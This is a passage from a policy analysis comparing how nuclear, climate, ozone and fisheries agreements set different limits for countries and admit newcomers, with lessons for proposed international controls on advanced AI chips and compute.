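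Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure on the Iran war and the five states' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the weapon states that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their promises regardless. The American delegate blamed Iran and said the meeting may have ended the review process's relevance.

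None of this changes anyone's legal obligations, and no member withdrew. Kimball (2026) judges in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that members still voice strong support for the treaty but have done little to follow through. The next review conference is in 2031.

### A Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adapts the nuclear model to AI. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the largest AI training runs and check that countries enforced them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to sell the most advanced chipmaking equipment, or large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

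The proposal borrows from Article III of the NPT, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to non-weapon states unless the IAEA can inspect it. The proposal has no equivalent of the NPT's 1967 cut-off, so a country that was refused chips could adopt the rules, pass the agency's checks and start buying. It also doesn't cap output, so factories in member countries could make as many chips as approved customers wanted.

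Members would mainly get access to the chips. The agency would also promote research and the sharing of AI's benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Members with strict rules would be less likely to lose business to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by not regulating them.

The agreement would have four stages. First, producers and sellers would record advanced chips in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second stage would add random audits, and the third would add security features in the chips, such as a way to check their location. Members would withhold chips from outsiders only in the last stage.

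Belfield gives two reasons to expect the threat to work. Chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. Chips also have few suppliers: many steps in making AI chips have one to three, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could run the scheme.

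Belfield expects the agreement to attract the same complaint of unfairness as the NPT. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy many chips and might resent losing access to them for lack of a regulator. China would probably be outside the agency at first. Belfield answers that American export controls already deny China advanced chips, and the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. That offer would help little unless Chinese officials believed that an agency run by American allies would ever certify China.

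The India waiver suggests that a large buyer could fail the agency's checks and still ask for an exception. Chip exporters would have the same commercial reasons to grant it that reactor exporters had in 2008.

Denying chips to outsiders also encourages them to make their own. Belfield accepts this but thinks they are years, if not decades, from succeeding. A new foundry in Japan or the United States would not pose this problem, because it would belong to the group of suppliers from the start. Members without factories would be promised chips rather than help in making them.

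## How have climate agreements set different limits for different countries?

The climate treaties, like the NPT, began by dividing states into two classes, and only the rich countries took on limits. Those countries then negotiated a separate limit for each of them, which is the closest parallel to chipmaking. Japan and the United States would both count as rich under any such division, so neither could ask for special terms on the ground that it is poor.

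### Fixed lists of countries

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 rests on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country has a duty to protect the climate, but some must do more than others. *Institutionalization of a cleavage* (Castro and Kammerer, 2021) traces the differences to how much countries emit per person and how much they emitted in the past.

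The convention applied this principle by dividing countries into two groups. Annex I lists the countries that belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 1992, along with the formerly communist countries of Europe. All others are "non-Annex I". Only Annex I countries accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in December 1997. Kyoto set no timetable for developing countries, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which had given them a later one.

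The list was hard to change. Before Kyoto, the European Union proposed a new list that would have included Mexico and South Korea, which had recently joined the OECD. Developing countries objected to new lists, and the chairman of the talks, Raúl Estrada of Argentina, kept the old one. Castro (2011) argues that the lists themselves changed how countries behaved, and cites observers who think they created an unnecessarily deep divide between countries. This is plausible, since a country with no limit has good reason to defend the category that exempts it.

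### The bargaining at Kyoto

The Protocol set each rich country's limit as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The limit applied to total emissions of six gases over five years, 2008 to 2012, so that one cold winter or one recession would not decide whether a country complied. Iceland, for example, emitted about 3.37 million tonnes in 1990. Its target was 110 percent of that, or 3.70 million tonnes a year and 18.5 million over the five years. This five-year total is called the country's "assigned amount" in the treaty.

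Several governments wanted a formula for the percentages, and each proposed one that suited itself. Australia, a major coal exporter, wanted easier targets for countries with fossil-fuel-intensive exports and growing populations. Iceland and Norway, which rely on hydropower, wanted easier targets for countries that already used a lot of renewable energy. Estrada collected all the proposed criteria in an annex to the draft treaty, but after months of talks the governments had not agreed on any of them.

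In the last days of the conference he gave governments until three o'clock on 9 December to send him their numbers. No new offers arrived, so he wrote his own list from earlier offers and what he had heard in the corridors. The European Union's 92 percent was roughly halfway between its own proposal of 85 and the American proposal of 100. The final figures are in the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* (1997) and *Targets for the first commitment period*.

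| Percentage of base-year emissions | Estrada's draft | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 92 | 92 |
| United States | 95 | 93 |
| Canada | 95 | 94 |
| Japan | 95.5 | 94 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 95 | 100 |
| New Zealand | 100 | 100 |
| Norway | 105 | 101 |
| Australia | 105 | 108 |
| Iceland | 110 | 110 |

Depledge (2022), in *The “top-down” Kyoto Protocol?*, disputes the common belief that the treaty imposed these targets on governments. The table supports her, as Russia, Ukraine and Australia ended up with easier targets than the chairman had given them, while the United States, Canada, Japan and Norway accepted harder ones.

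The overall goal was a cut of at least 5 percent, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. That total came from adding the national targets together rather than dividing up a fixed amount, so when Australia got three more points, no other country had to give up three.

Australia also gained from a change to its baseline. In the final stage of the conference, it won a rule that let countries include emissions from clearing forests in their base year if clearing was a net source of emissions. Land clearing produced 23 percent of Australia's emissions in 1990, and the Australia Institute's *Cheating our way towards Kyoto* points out that the government knew clearing had fallen sharply since then.

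Suppose Australia emitted 100 units in 1990, 23 of them from land clearing. Its limit is 108 units. If land clearing falls to 16 units and stays there, all other emissions can grow from 77 units to 92, a rise of 19 percent. Australia had entered the talks asking for 18 percent. The Australia Institute, a think tank that was very critical of the deal, said the delegation won the deal by threatening to walk out. Even so, Australia did not ratify the treaty until 2007.

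### How the European Union divided its share

The Kyoto Protocol allowed a group of countries to pool their emissions limits. If the group's total stayed within the combined limit, every member counted as compliant. The EU, which then had 15 members, used this rule to let some of them increase their emissions a lot. Unlike the targets set at Kyoto, the members' shares had to fit within a fixed total.

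A formula did play a part here. The Dutch government, which was about to chair EU meetings, hired researchers at Utrecht University to work out what each member could reasonably contribute. Two of them, Phylipsen and Blok, describe the result in *European experiences with burden sharing in climate change* (2013). The researchers called it the Triptych approach after the three main obstacles to a deal: differences in members' amount of heavy industry, energy sources and standard of living. To reflect these differences, they divided each country's emissions into three parts.

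For electricity, they reduced the expected growth in demand to allow for more efficient use. They then set a minimum share for renewable energy and a maximum for coal and oil. Each country could make its own choice about nuclear power.

The researchers assumed that energy efficiency in heavy industry, such as steel and chemicals, would improve at the same yearly rate in every country. Firms in these industries compete across borders, and the researchers did not want a national limit to put a country with a lot of heavy industry at a disadvantage.

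The third part covered homes, transport, offices, farms and light industry, and it let poorer countries increase their emissions. The researchers assumed that emissions per person in these sectors would converge by 2030. Suppose a poor country emitted 2 tonnes per person in 1990, a rich one emitted 5, and both were due to reach 3. By 2010 they would be halfway there, so the poor country could emit 2.5 tonnes per person, a rise of 25 percent, and the rich one 4, a cut of 20 percent. Multiplying a country's figure by its expected population gives its allowance for these sectors, and adding the three parts gives the national total.

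The researchers did not mean the formula to replace bargaining. At a workshop in Dublin in September 1996, negotiators put anonymous stickers on charts to show what they thought the EU should offer. To their surprise, they agreed on a cut of about 15 percent, although their governments' official offers added up to only 3 percent. At a second workshop, in January 1997, they wrote down what each of the other countries should do, also anonymously. The Dutch then negotiated with each government separately and gave the poorer ones slightly more room.

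Ministers agreed on shares in March 1997. Most countries that had offered less than the formula suggested tightened their offers by about 10 percentage points, and Ireland tightened its offer by 20. Greece, France and Portugal hardly changed theirs. The shares still added up to a cut of only 10 percent, and ministers left the other 5 percentage points for later.

Phylipsen and Blok helped invent the method and worked for the Dutch side, so they may overrate it. Ordinary pressure from a determined chair could have produced some of the same movement. But they report that the formula was not used in the final round. Kyoto gave the EU a smaller cut, 8 percent, and covered more gases, so members had to renegotiate their shares in 1998. Britain chaired the talks by then and did not use the new calculations. Members mostly asked who had conceded least the first time. Portugal's limit fell from 140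 percent to 127.

UNFCCC's *Agreement between the European Community and its Member States* (2002) gives expected growth, energy mix and industrial structure as the official reasons for the differences. The final shares ranged from 72 percent for Luxembourg to 127 percent for Portugal. Here is how some of them compare with actual emissions in 2002, as reported by the European Environment Agency.

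| Change from base year | Limit for 2008–12 | Actual in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | +27% | +41% |
| Greece | +25% | +26.5% |
| Spain | +15% | +39% |
| Ireland | +13% | +29% |
| France | 0 | −2% |
| Germany | −21% | −19% |
| Denmark | −21% | −1% |
| Luxembourg | −28% | −15% |

The four countries with the largest allowed increases could together add about 92 million tonnes a year. Germany promised to cut 263 million tonnes, nearly three times as much, so its cut alone could offset all four increases. The collapse of East German industry after 1990 had already produced part of that cut. In a growing industry, it is much harder to find a country that can make such a large cut.

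All four had used up their growth allowances by 2002, six years before the limits took effect. By 2011, after the financial crisis, emissions had fallen to 7.5 percent above the base year in Greece and 3.4 percent above it in Ireland, according to the European Environment Agency. Both countries were then well within their limits.

Other governments thought the EU was applying a double standard, because before Kyoto it had opposed different targets for rich countries in general while planning them for its own members. Australia made the point by proposing that national targets range from a 30 percent cut to a 40 percent increase, the same range as in the EU's plan. The EU replied that agreeing on shares had been difficult enough among 15 countries already in a union. This was a fair answer, because those countries had common institutions and a fund for their poorer regions. Officials in Canada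 and China later considered using the Triptych method to divide national targets between provinces but did not adopt it. Phylipsen and Blok say that the shares there ended up reflecting political power.

### A simpler rule for 2020

The EU used income per person to set its members' emissions limits for 2020. The Commission's proposal gave Bulgaria, the poorest member, a limit 20 percent above its 2005 emissions. Ireland and Luxembourg, the richest, had to cut theirs by 20 percent, and a country with average income had to cut by 12 percent. The other limits lay on straight lines between these points, so a country with income halfway between Bulgaria's and the average could increase its emissions by 4 percent.

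Ireland had gone from one of the largest growth allowances to one of the deepest cuts because it had become rich. The parties to the Montreal Protocol never managed to make this change for South Korea or Singapore. The EU had an advantage because its target expired and it had to negotiate a new one anyway. The limits it put into law still let Romania's emissions grow by 19 percent and Poland's by 14 percent. The European Union (2018) regulation required even Bulgaria to return to its 2005 level by 2030.

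The income rule did not apply to power stations and heavy industry. By then they belonged to the EU carbon market, which had its own cap and a reserve for new plants. Giving factories in poor countries more allowances would have favoured them over identical factories elsewhere, so governments shared out the money from selling allowances instead. Chip factories also compete with factories abroad, so the same objection would apply to giving foundries a larger quota because of the country they are in.

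### Iceland's smelters

Iceland already had the most generous percentage limit at Kyoto, but it said this was not enough. It had about 270,000 people, and one new factory could use up its whole allowance.

Aluminium smelters release carbon dioxide even when they run on clean electricity, because the process burns away carbon electrodes. Making a tonne of aluminium releases about 1.54 tonnes of the gas. A smelter making 90,000 tonnes a year would have added more than 6 percent to Iceland's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, but only about 0.001 percent to those of the rich countries as a group.

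A larger country could have offset new emissions by cutting others. Iceland could not easily do so, because it already got 99.9 percent of its electricity from renewable sources. It had made most of the necessary investments before 1990, so the treaty's 1990 baseline gave it no credit for them. Iceland told the Kyoto conference that it could not accept the treaty unless the other countries solved this problem, and they agreed to look into it.

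UNFCCC's *Impacts of single projects on emissions in the commitment period* (1998) records the debate that followed. The EU asked why Iceland could not buy allowances from other countries. Iceland replied that the market did not exist yet and that the cost would outweigh the benefit. Canada asked whether an exception for one country would lead others to want their own. The Marshall Islands, speaking for an alliance of small island states, made the same objection more strongly. It disliked granting exemptions before the treaty was in force, especially to a country already allowed to increase its emissions by 10 percent.

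Iceland responded by accepting an upper limit on the tonnage and pointing out that the exception would end in 2012. Governments adopted the rule as Decision 14/CP.7 in Marrakesh in November 2001. Iceland's name does not appear in the terms in UNFCCC's *Impact of single projects on emissions in the commitment period* (2001), but few other countries could have met them.

| Condition | Threshold | Iceland |
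|---|---|---|
| Size of the country | Under 0.05% of rich countries' CO2 in 1990, or about 6.9 million tonnes | 0.016%, or 2.2 million tonnes |
| Size of the project | Adds more than 5% to the country's 1990 CO2 in any one year | More than about 108,000 tonnes |
| Start date | New or expanded since 1990 | Four plants |
| Energy | Renewable, with lower emissions per unit made | Hydropower and geothermal |
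| Technology | Best available | Compared with European benchmarks |
| Upper limit | 1.6 million tonnes a year on average | 8 million tonnes over five years |

Iceland could exclude the project's process emissions from its national total only to the extent that they would have pushed the country over its limit. It could not sell any of this extra room, which prevented it from claiming the full 8 million tonnes and selling what it did not need.

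The Government of Iceland's *Iceland's emissions for the Kyoto CP1* shows that Iceland emitted 23.4 million tonnes in the five years, about 39 percent above its 1990 rate. Its assigned amount was 18.5 million tonnes, which credits for land-use projects raised to 20.1 million. The decision covered the remaining 3.26 million tonnes, about 41 percent of the maximum it allowed. Without it, Iceland would have had to buy allowances or break the treaty.

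Reviewers rejected 166,359 tonnes of the claim. Two of the four plants had built new production lines and also increased output from their old ones. The reviewers accepted the new lines but not the extra output from the old ones, because better operation of an existing line is not an expansion. The rejection did not affect compliance, since 5.9 million tonnes still qualified.

This rule was looser than the Montreal Protocol's allowance for half-built plants in that it had no deadline for starting construction. In 1998 Iceland named three projects, two of them expansions, but by 2012 an Alcoa smelter that was not on that list had also qualified. The fixed tonnage, rather than a deadline, limited how much the rule could be used.

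Iceland argued that the exception would help the climate because smelters elsewhere often run on coal. It estimated the saving at 19.1 million tonnes over five years, compared with smelters powered by gas. The saving was smaller if some of Iceland's aluminium added to world output instead of replacing production elsewhere. Either way, the risk to the treaty was tiny, and the feared rush of other exemptions did not follow. After 2012 Iceland joined the EU's common target, under which the EU carbon market's cap limited the emissions that market covered.

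### Surplus allowances in Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine got a target of 100 percent, which let them emit as much as they had in 1990. This was far more than they needed, because their economies had collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up, and emissions in both countries fell by more than a third in the 1990s.

The Protocol also let countries trade emission allowances. Suppose one country has a limit of 100 and emits 65, and a second has a limit of 94. Without trade, they can emit at most 159 together, as long as the first country's emissions do not grow. If the first sells its spare 35, the second can emit 129 and the total can rise to 194. Both countries have complied, though the seller has done nothing to reduce emissions. Critics called these surplus allowances "hot air".

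The negotiators knew about the collapse when they chose the baseline, since most of it had already happened by 1997. Estrada's draft would have given both countries 95 percent, which would also have left a large surplus. One can defend the easier target as a growth allowance for countries that expected to recover, but then it should have come with Iceland's condition that nobody could sell the unused part. Governments did something similar in 2012, when they agreed on limits for 2013 to 2020 and cancelled any new allowance above a country's average emissions in 2008–10.

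### The American refusal

In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period. The American delegation still accepted a 7 percent cut at Kyoto. Depledge writes that the treaty "quite clearly could never enjoy" the Senate's consent. President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

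The senators complained that American factories would have to pay for cuts while Chinese ones would not. China's emissions grew quickly, and in the mid-2000s it overtook the United States as the largest emitter while still having no limit. Developing countries replied that rich countries had caused most of the warming and still emitted far more per person. Both arguments were correct, but the fixed lists allowed no compromise, such as a limit that would begin once a country reached a certain income.

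The refusal also made Russia more important. The treaty could take effect only if rich countries with 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions supported it, and without the United States that was impossible unless Russia joined. Canada was far above its limit when it gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could penalize it.

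### Self-set targets under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the argument over lists by having every country set its own target. Countries must submit a new target every five years, and each should go further than the last, but they have no legal duty to meet them. The agreement keeps the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" but adds "in the light of different national circumstances", so a country's obligations no longer depend only on which list it was on in 1992.

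This design also allowed the US president to accept the agreement without Senate approval. Depledge notes that this was possible only because the agreement contained no commitments beyond those of the 1992 convention.

She thinks people exaggerate the contrast between Paris and Kyoto, since countries mostly chose their own targets at Kyoto too. But the chairman at Kyoto pressed governments to improve their offers, and the resulting targets became binding. Under Paris, nobody has the authority to make a country revise its target.

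Self-set targets therefore cannot guarantee a fixed total on their own. Suppose the cap is 100 units, and of the two producers in the earlier example, one makes 95 and the other plans to make 20. If each sets its own limit, the total is 115. Someone has to remove the extra 15, and the obvious method is to shrink every request in proportion, which would give them about 83 and 17. But then each has a reason to exaggerate. If the small producer asks for 40 instead of 20, its share rises from about 17 to about 30.

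Countries' climate plans also fall short of their shared goal. By 18 November 2026, 167 countries had submitted new targets, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's climate conference. The draft puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries carry out their current plans in full, compared with a goal of well below 2°C. It also notes that some projections from before 2015 exceeded 4°C and credits the agreement with significant progress, although cheaper solar and wind power probably contributed too.

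### The Antalya conference

That draft never became a decision. The conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November, two days late, without the overall agreement its hosts had wanted to call the Antalya Pact.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the collapse. They report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak terms on finance. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, describes divisions over money and fairness as well as fossil fuels.

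The old dispute about responsibility appears throughout the draft. One paragraph says that scientists had told rich countries to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020, and that they did not. Another says that past emissions have used up at least four fifths of what the world could emit for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. So little is left that almost any share for a country that still wants to grow must come from another country's share.

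Governments adopted narrower decisions, including ones on finance and adaptation, but could not agree on guidance about what features a national target should have. They put that question on the agenda for their next session.

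## How do quota systems make room for new entrants that are not poor?

Some quota systems make room for newcomers regardless of their income. The EU's carbon market sets aside allowances for new factories, the Montreal Protocol lets countries transfer production rights to each other, and fishing agreements let newcomers negotiate for part of the catch.

### The EU's new-entrant reserve

A factory in the EU carbon market must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the EU caps the number of allowances. According to the European Commission, the EU set aside 57 percent of the allowances for 2021 to 2030 to auction and 43 percent mainly to give to factories free. Existing factories receive free allowances in proportion to their past production. A new factory has no past production, so it gets them from a reserve instead.

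| Period | Size of the reserve |
|---|---|
| 2005–12 | Each government chose its own |
| 2013–20 | 5 percent of all allowances, or about 780 million, of which 300 million went to fund carbon capture and renewable energy |
| 2021–30 | 331.3 million at the start |

The last figure comes from the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)538* (2024) and equals about a fifth of the 2021 cap. Of these allowances, 200 million came from the Market Stability Reserve, where the EU keeps surplus allowances to support the price, and the rest were left over from the previous period. Existing factories therefore gave up nothing from the new cap. Using a surplus, if one exists, is an easy way to make room for new entrants.

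The owner of a new plant claims free allowances by applying to the national government once the plant is running and reporting its output. Officials multiply the output by a benchmark, a number of allowances per tonne of product that reflects the cleanest tenth of European plants. If the benchmark is 0.7 and the plant makes a million tonnes a year, it gets up to 700,000 free allowances. If it emits 800,000 tonnes, it has to buy at least 100,000 more.

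Before 2021, officials used the plant's capacity and a standard rate of use. Basing the claim on actual output gives the owner less reason to exaggerate the plant's size.

When a factory closes or cuts production sharply, its free allowances go back into the reserve for newcomers. By June 2024 the total free allocation for 2021–25 was 112.2 million allowances below the original plan, so closures and cutbacks apparently released more than new plants took. Up to 200 million allowances that newcomers have not used by the end of 2030 will return to the Market Stability Reserve.

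A reserve can also run out. *Free Allocation*, part of the rules of Britain's own carbon market, lets new plants draw on the reserve until it is empty. The government may also auction allowances from the reserve, even if that empties it early.

If a carbon market's reserve for new entrants runs out, the owner of a new plant can still buy allowances and open it. Under an output cap without trading, the plant would have to stand idle.

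Economists have long objected that free allowances subsidise new polluters. At €70 each, the 700,000 allowances in the example are worth €49 million a year, and the company gets them only if it builds the plant. It loses them if it closes the plant, so it may keep an old factory open just to keep them. The early rules were worse. Germany gave a new coal power station up to twice as many free allowances per unit of electricity as a new gas one. New power stations in most of the EU must now buy their allowances.

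Giving new plants free allowances does limited damage under a cap, because the allowances come out of a fixed total. Fairness is also a good argument for it. If existing factories get free allowances and a new competitor has to buy them, the system protects the existing factories.

Auctioning every allowance would answer both objections, because newcomers and existing firms would pay the same price. Christoph proposes something close to this for AI developers in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. Developers would need tradable permits for the computing power they use in high-stakes training runs, and permit auctions would raise money for safety audits and for countries with little AI infrastructure. The proposal doesn't set aside permits for newcomers. Auctions would make this less necessary, though richer companies might still outbid a start-up every time.

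### Transfers under the Montreal Protocol

Article 2(5) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets a country transfer any part of its production limit to another for one or more years, and neither country has to be poor. Their combined output must stay within their combined limits. Both must notify the Secretariat of the terms and duration by the time the transfer happens, but they don't need the other members' approval.

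The treaty uses the term "industrial rationalization" for transfers that make production more efficient or prevent shortages when plants close. Suppose two countries each have a limit of 10,000 tonnes and one plant of that size, and the treaty then halves both limits. Each plant would run at 50 percent of capacity, which is uneconomic. If one country closes its plant and transfers its 5,000 tonnes to the other, the other can run its plant at full capacity.

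Under the same rule, a country with a new plant and no baseline could take over the 5,000 tonnes and start production without raising the total.

The original 1987 *Montreal Protocol* let two countries transfer production limits only if at least one of them had made less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986. The members removed that condition in 1990. A separate rule allows transfers of HCFC consumption limits, but only between developed countries, and only if the country giving up its limit used no more than 0.25 kilograms of CFCs per person in 1989.

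A transfer of production rights is closer to a lease than a sale. When the members later recalculated developed countries' allowances for "basic domestic needs", they counted transferred rights toward the country that had given them up, not the one that had received them. A latecomer that relied on such transfers could therefore produce for years and still have no baseline of its own.

It is unclear how often countries have used these transfers, or whether any newcomer entered the industry this way. Both the EU and the United States wrote procedures for them into their laws, so they must have expected some demand. But the limits on CFCs soon began falling to zero, so a company planning a new plant could not expect to earn back its cost. A transfer could still benefit a company that wanted to combine two old plants for a few years.

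Transfers have two other weaknesses. A country may transfer rights it was not using, as Russia could with its surplus emission allowances. The buyer also needs a willing seller, and in an industry with few producers, the likely sellers are the buyer's competitors, who may prefer to keep it out.

### Joining a fishing agreement

Each coastal country controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shore. Boats from any country may fish beyond that limit, and many valuable fish stocks cross it. Regional organisations set a total catch for these stocks and divide it among their members.

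The *Fish Stocks Agreement* (1995), a UN treaty, requires regional fisheries management organisations to be open to any country with a "real interest" in the fishery, a term the treaty does not define. Only countries that follow an organisation's rules may fish the stocks it manages. Members must also agree on how to accommodate newcomers.

Article 11 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement lists what countries must consider when they decide a newcomer's share. The list includes the state of the stock, how much fishing already takes place, and what each country has contributed to conservation and research. It also includes the needs of communities and economies that depend on fishing, and the interests of developing countries whose waters contain the stock. The article doesn't weight these factors or set a minimum share, so a rich newcomer has a right to be considered but isn't guaranteed any of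 the catch.

In practice, fisheries bodies have offered newcomers little. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization announced in 1999 that its stocks were "fully allocated" for the foreseeable future, according to *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks*, from the FAO, the UN's food agency. New members could expect to fish mainly stocks that had no quotas yet, or to share a leftover quota labelled "Others". The equivalent body for the north-east Atlantic drafted similar guidance, but was slightly more generous to countries that had already cooperated as non-members, letting them bring part of their quota with them.

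### The new member problem

Existing members have a reason to give newcomers only a small quota. The economists Veijo Kaitala and Gordon Munro showed in 1997 that if newcomers can expect a free share, countries may never agree to conserve the fish. This is called the new member problem.

This simple example uses invented numbers and ignores interest. Four countries have overfished a stock. If they carry on, each earns 5 a year, or 75 over fifteen years. If they stop fishing for seven years, the stock recovers, and each can then earn 10 a year for eight years, or 80 in total. Stopping therefore leaves each country only 5 better off. In the eighth year, a fifth country arrives and wants to fish too.

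| What happens | Each founder earns | Newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|
| The founders never stop fishing | 75 | 0 |
| They stop, and no newcomer arrives | 80 | 0 |
| Newcomer gets a free equal share | 64 | 64 |
| Newcomer is refused and takes 10 a year anyway | 60 | 80 |
| Newcomer waits five years for its free share | 74 | 24 |
| Newcomer pays each founder 12 for its share | 76 | 16 |

A newcomer given a free share earns as much as each founder after it arrives, though it gave up nothing during the seven lean years. The founders would have done better to keep overfishing, and they will if they foresee this. But refusing the newcomer makes things worse for them if it can fish on the high seas without their permission. Of the options that let it in, only requiring it to pay for its share leaves the founders better off than if they had never stopped overfishing.

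Outsiders do turn up, as Australia and New Zealand found on the South Tasman Rise. In 1997 they agreed to limit their catch of orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-sea fish, to 2,100 tonnes a year there, with no provision for other countries. In the 1999–2000 season three boats flying South Africa's flag and one flying Belize's arrived. They left under diplomatic pressure, but by some accounts they had taken as much as 6,200 tonnes. Two seasons later the total catch was under 190 tonnes.

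Newcomers were not the only cause of that collapse. The two partners had already accused each other of cheating, and their own boats caught almost 3,700 tonnes in the season when the outsiders came. The figure for the outsiders is also hardly more reliable than rumour.

Treaty law is a weak defence against outsiders, because a country that has not joined the Fish Stocks Agreement can argue that the agreement doesn't bind it. Members can instead refuse to buy its fish. Japan, for example, requires tuna importers to report where the fish was caught, and could use those reports to keep out unregulated catches.

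### Buying in or waiting

Pintassilgo's *The New Member Problem* tested the two main remedies with a computer model of Atlantic bluefin tuna. In the eastern Atlantic, the most profitable plan was to stop fishing for five years and then catch 40,000 tonnes a year. The newcomers in the model were distant-water fleets, which fish far from home with longlines (lines carrying many baited hooks). They arrived when fishing resumed and took part of the longline quota.

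At the start, newcomers posed no threat to the agreement. The stock was in such bad condition that the members earned almost nothing without cooperating, so they would have cooperated even if newcomers were going to get 90 percent of the longline quota.

Once the stock had recovered, leaving the agreement became much more attractive. The existing distant-water countries could expect $635 million from cooperating if nobody new joined, and $386 million if cooperation broke down. Their return from cooperating fell to $445 million if newcomers got 30 percent of the longline quota, and to $318 million if newcomers got 50 percent. Above about 39 percent, they would do better if cooperation broke down. The EU countries relied less on longlines and would still have gained from cooperating at any newcomer share in the model.

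Members therefore have good reason to settle the terms for newcomers early, while all of them still need the agreement.

Making newcomers wait helped the existing members only a little when countries discounted future income by 4 percent a year. If newcomers took a quarter of the longline quota, the distant-water countries lost $126 million, and a five-year wait restored $26 million of that. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the wait restored about 70 percent of the loss, because countries that discount so heavily care mostly about the first few years.

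Buying quota worked better. A permanent right to catch 1 percent of the total by longline would cost about $26.6 million. The newcomers' quarter of the longline quota is about 8 percent of the total catch, so they would pay about $213 million, exactly what they could expect to earn from it. A newcomer would gain only if it could fish more cheaply than the seller.

The model assumes that if one member leaves, all the others stop cooperating. Real members might carry on in a smaller group, so the breaking point is only a rough guide. The finding that payment protects members better than delay is more robust because it does not depend on the exact numbers.

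Pintassilgo also raises the question of fairness, since the first countries to arrive would get permanent rights free and every later one would have to pay them. FAO adds that poor countries may not be able to afford a quota. A rich latecomer can complain that the arrangement is unfair, but not that it can't afford a quota.

### Iceland and the mackerel

Mackerel began to appear in Icelandic waters in large numbers in the mid-2000s. Iceland caught almost none in 2005 but more than 100,000 tonnes a year by 2008. The countries that had always fished mackerel wanted to keep most of the catch, and for years they could not agree with Iceland on its share. In 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands made a deal without Iceland, and Iceland set its own quota of 147,547 tonnes, as IceNews' *Iceland sets mackerel quota* (2014) reported.

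Iceland finally joined an agreement in December 2025. Norway, the UK and the Faroe Islands adjusted some of the shares in their 2024 three-way deal to bring Iceland in, according to the fishing news site FiskerForum (2025). The terms are in the *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) between the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom.

| | Share before transfers | Share after transfers | Tonnes in 2026 |
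|---|---|---|---|
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| UK | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,348 |

Iceland traded two percentage points of its mackerel share, or about 6,000 tonnes, for access to Faroese and Norwegian waters, FiskerForum reports. It is allowed to catch up to 60 percent of its mackerel in Norway's zone. After the transfers, Iceland's quota was about a fifth of the one it had set itself in 2014, partly because the total quota had shrunk.

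The four countries set the total for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes, which was 48 percent less than in 2025, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it* reported that the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fish stocks, had recommended no more than 174,357 tonnes. The agreed total was 71 percent above that. Countries can admit a newcomer more easily when they don't have to keep the total within the scientists' limit.

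The EU, which also shares the stock, complained that the four had not consulted it. Its fishing industry, which had to follow the scientific advice, accused them of "institutionalised overfishing" (Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*). The critics have a point about incentives, since Iceland's years of fishing outside any agreement strengthened its claim to a share. But Iceland had a better claim than most newcomers because the fish had moved into its own waters, where it had a right to catch them.

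The four countries' shares add up to 79.45 percent, which leaves about a fifth for the EU, Greenland and everyone else. Russia set itself a 2026 quota of 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5 percent of the limit. The five countries' quotas therefore came to about 102 percent of the limit, not counting the EU or Greenland.

The north-east Atlantic fisheries body responded by limiting Russia to 1,495 tonnes of mackerel in international waters from 28 August 2026. Other members may not refuel Russian boats carrying more than that or take fish from them at sea, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Iceland, which was itself an outsider until recently, is also applying the restrictions.

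A larger catch may make the next round of bargaining easier. ICES advises a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, twice its previous figure, because the spawning stock has risen above the safety limit (Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11 percent cut, probably because it compares the advice with the catch expected in 2026. That catch would then be about 395,000 tonnes, almost a third more than the four countries' limit.

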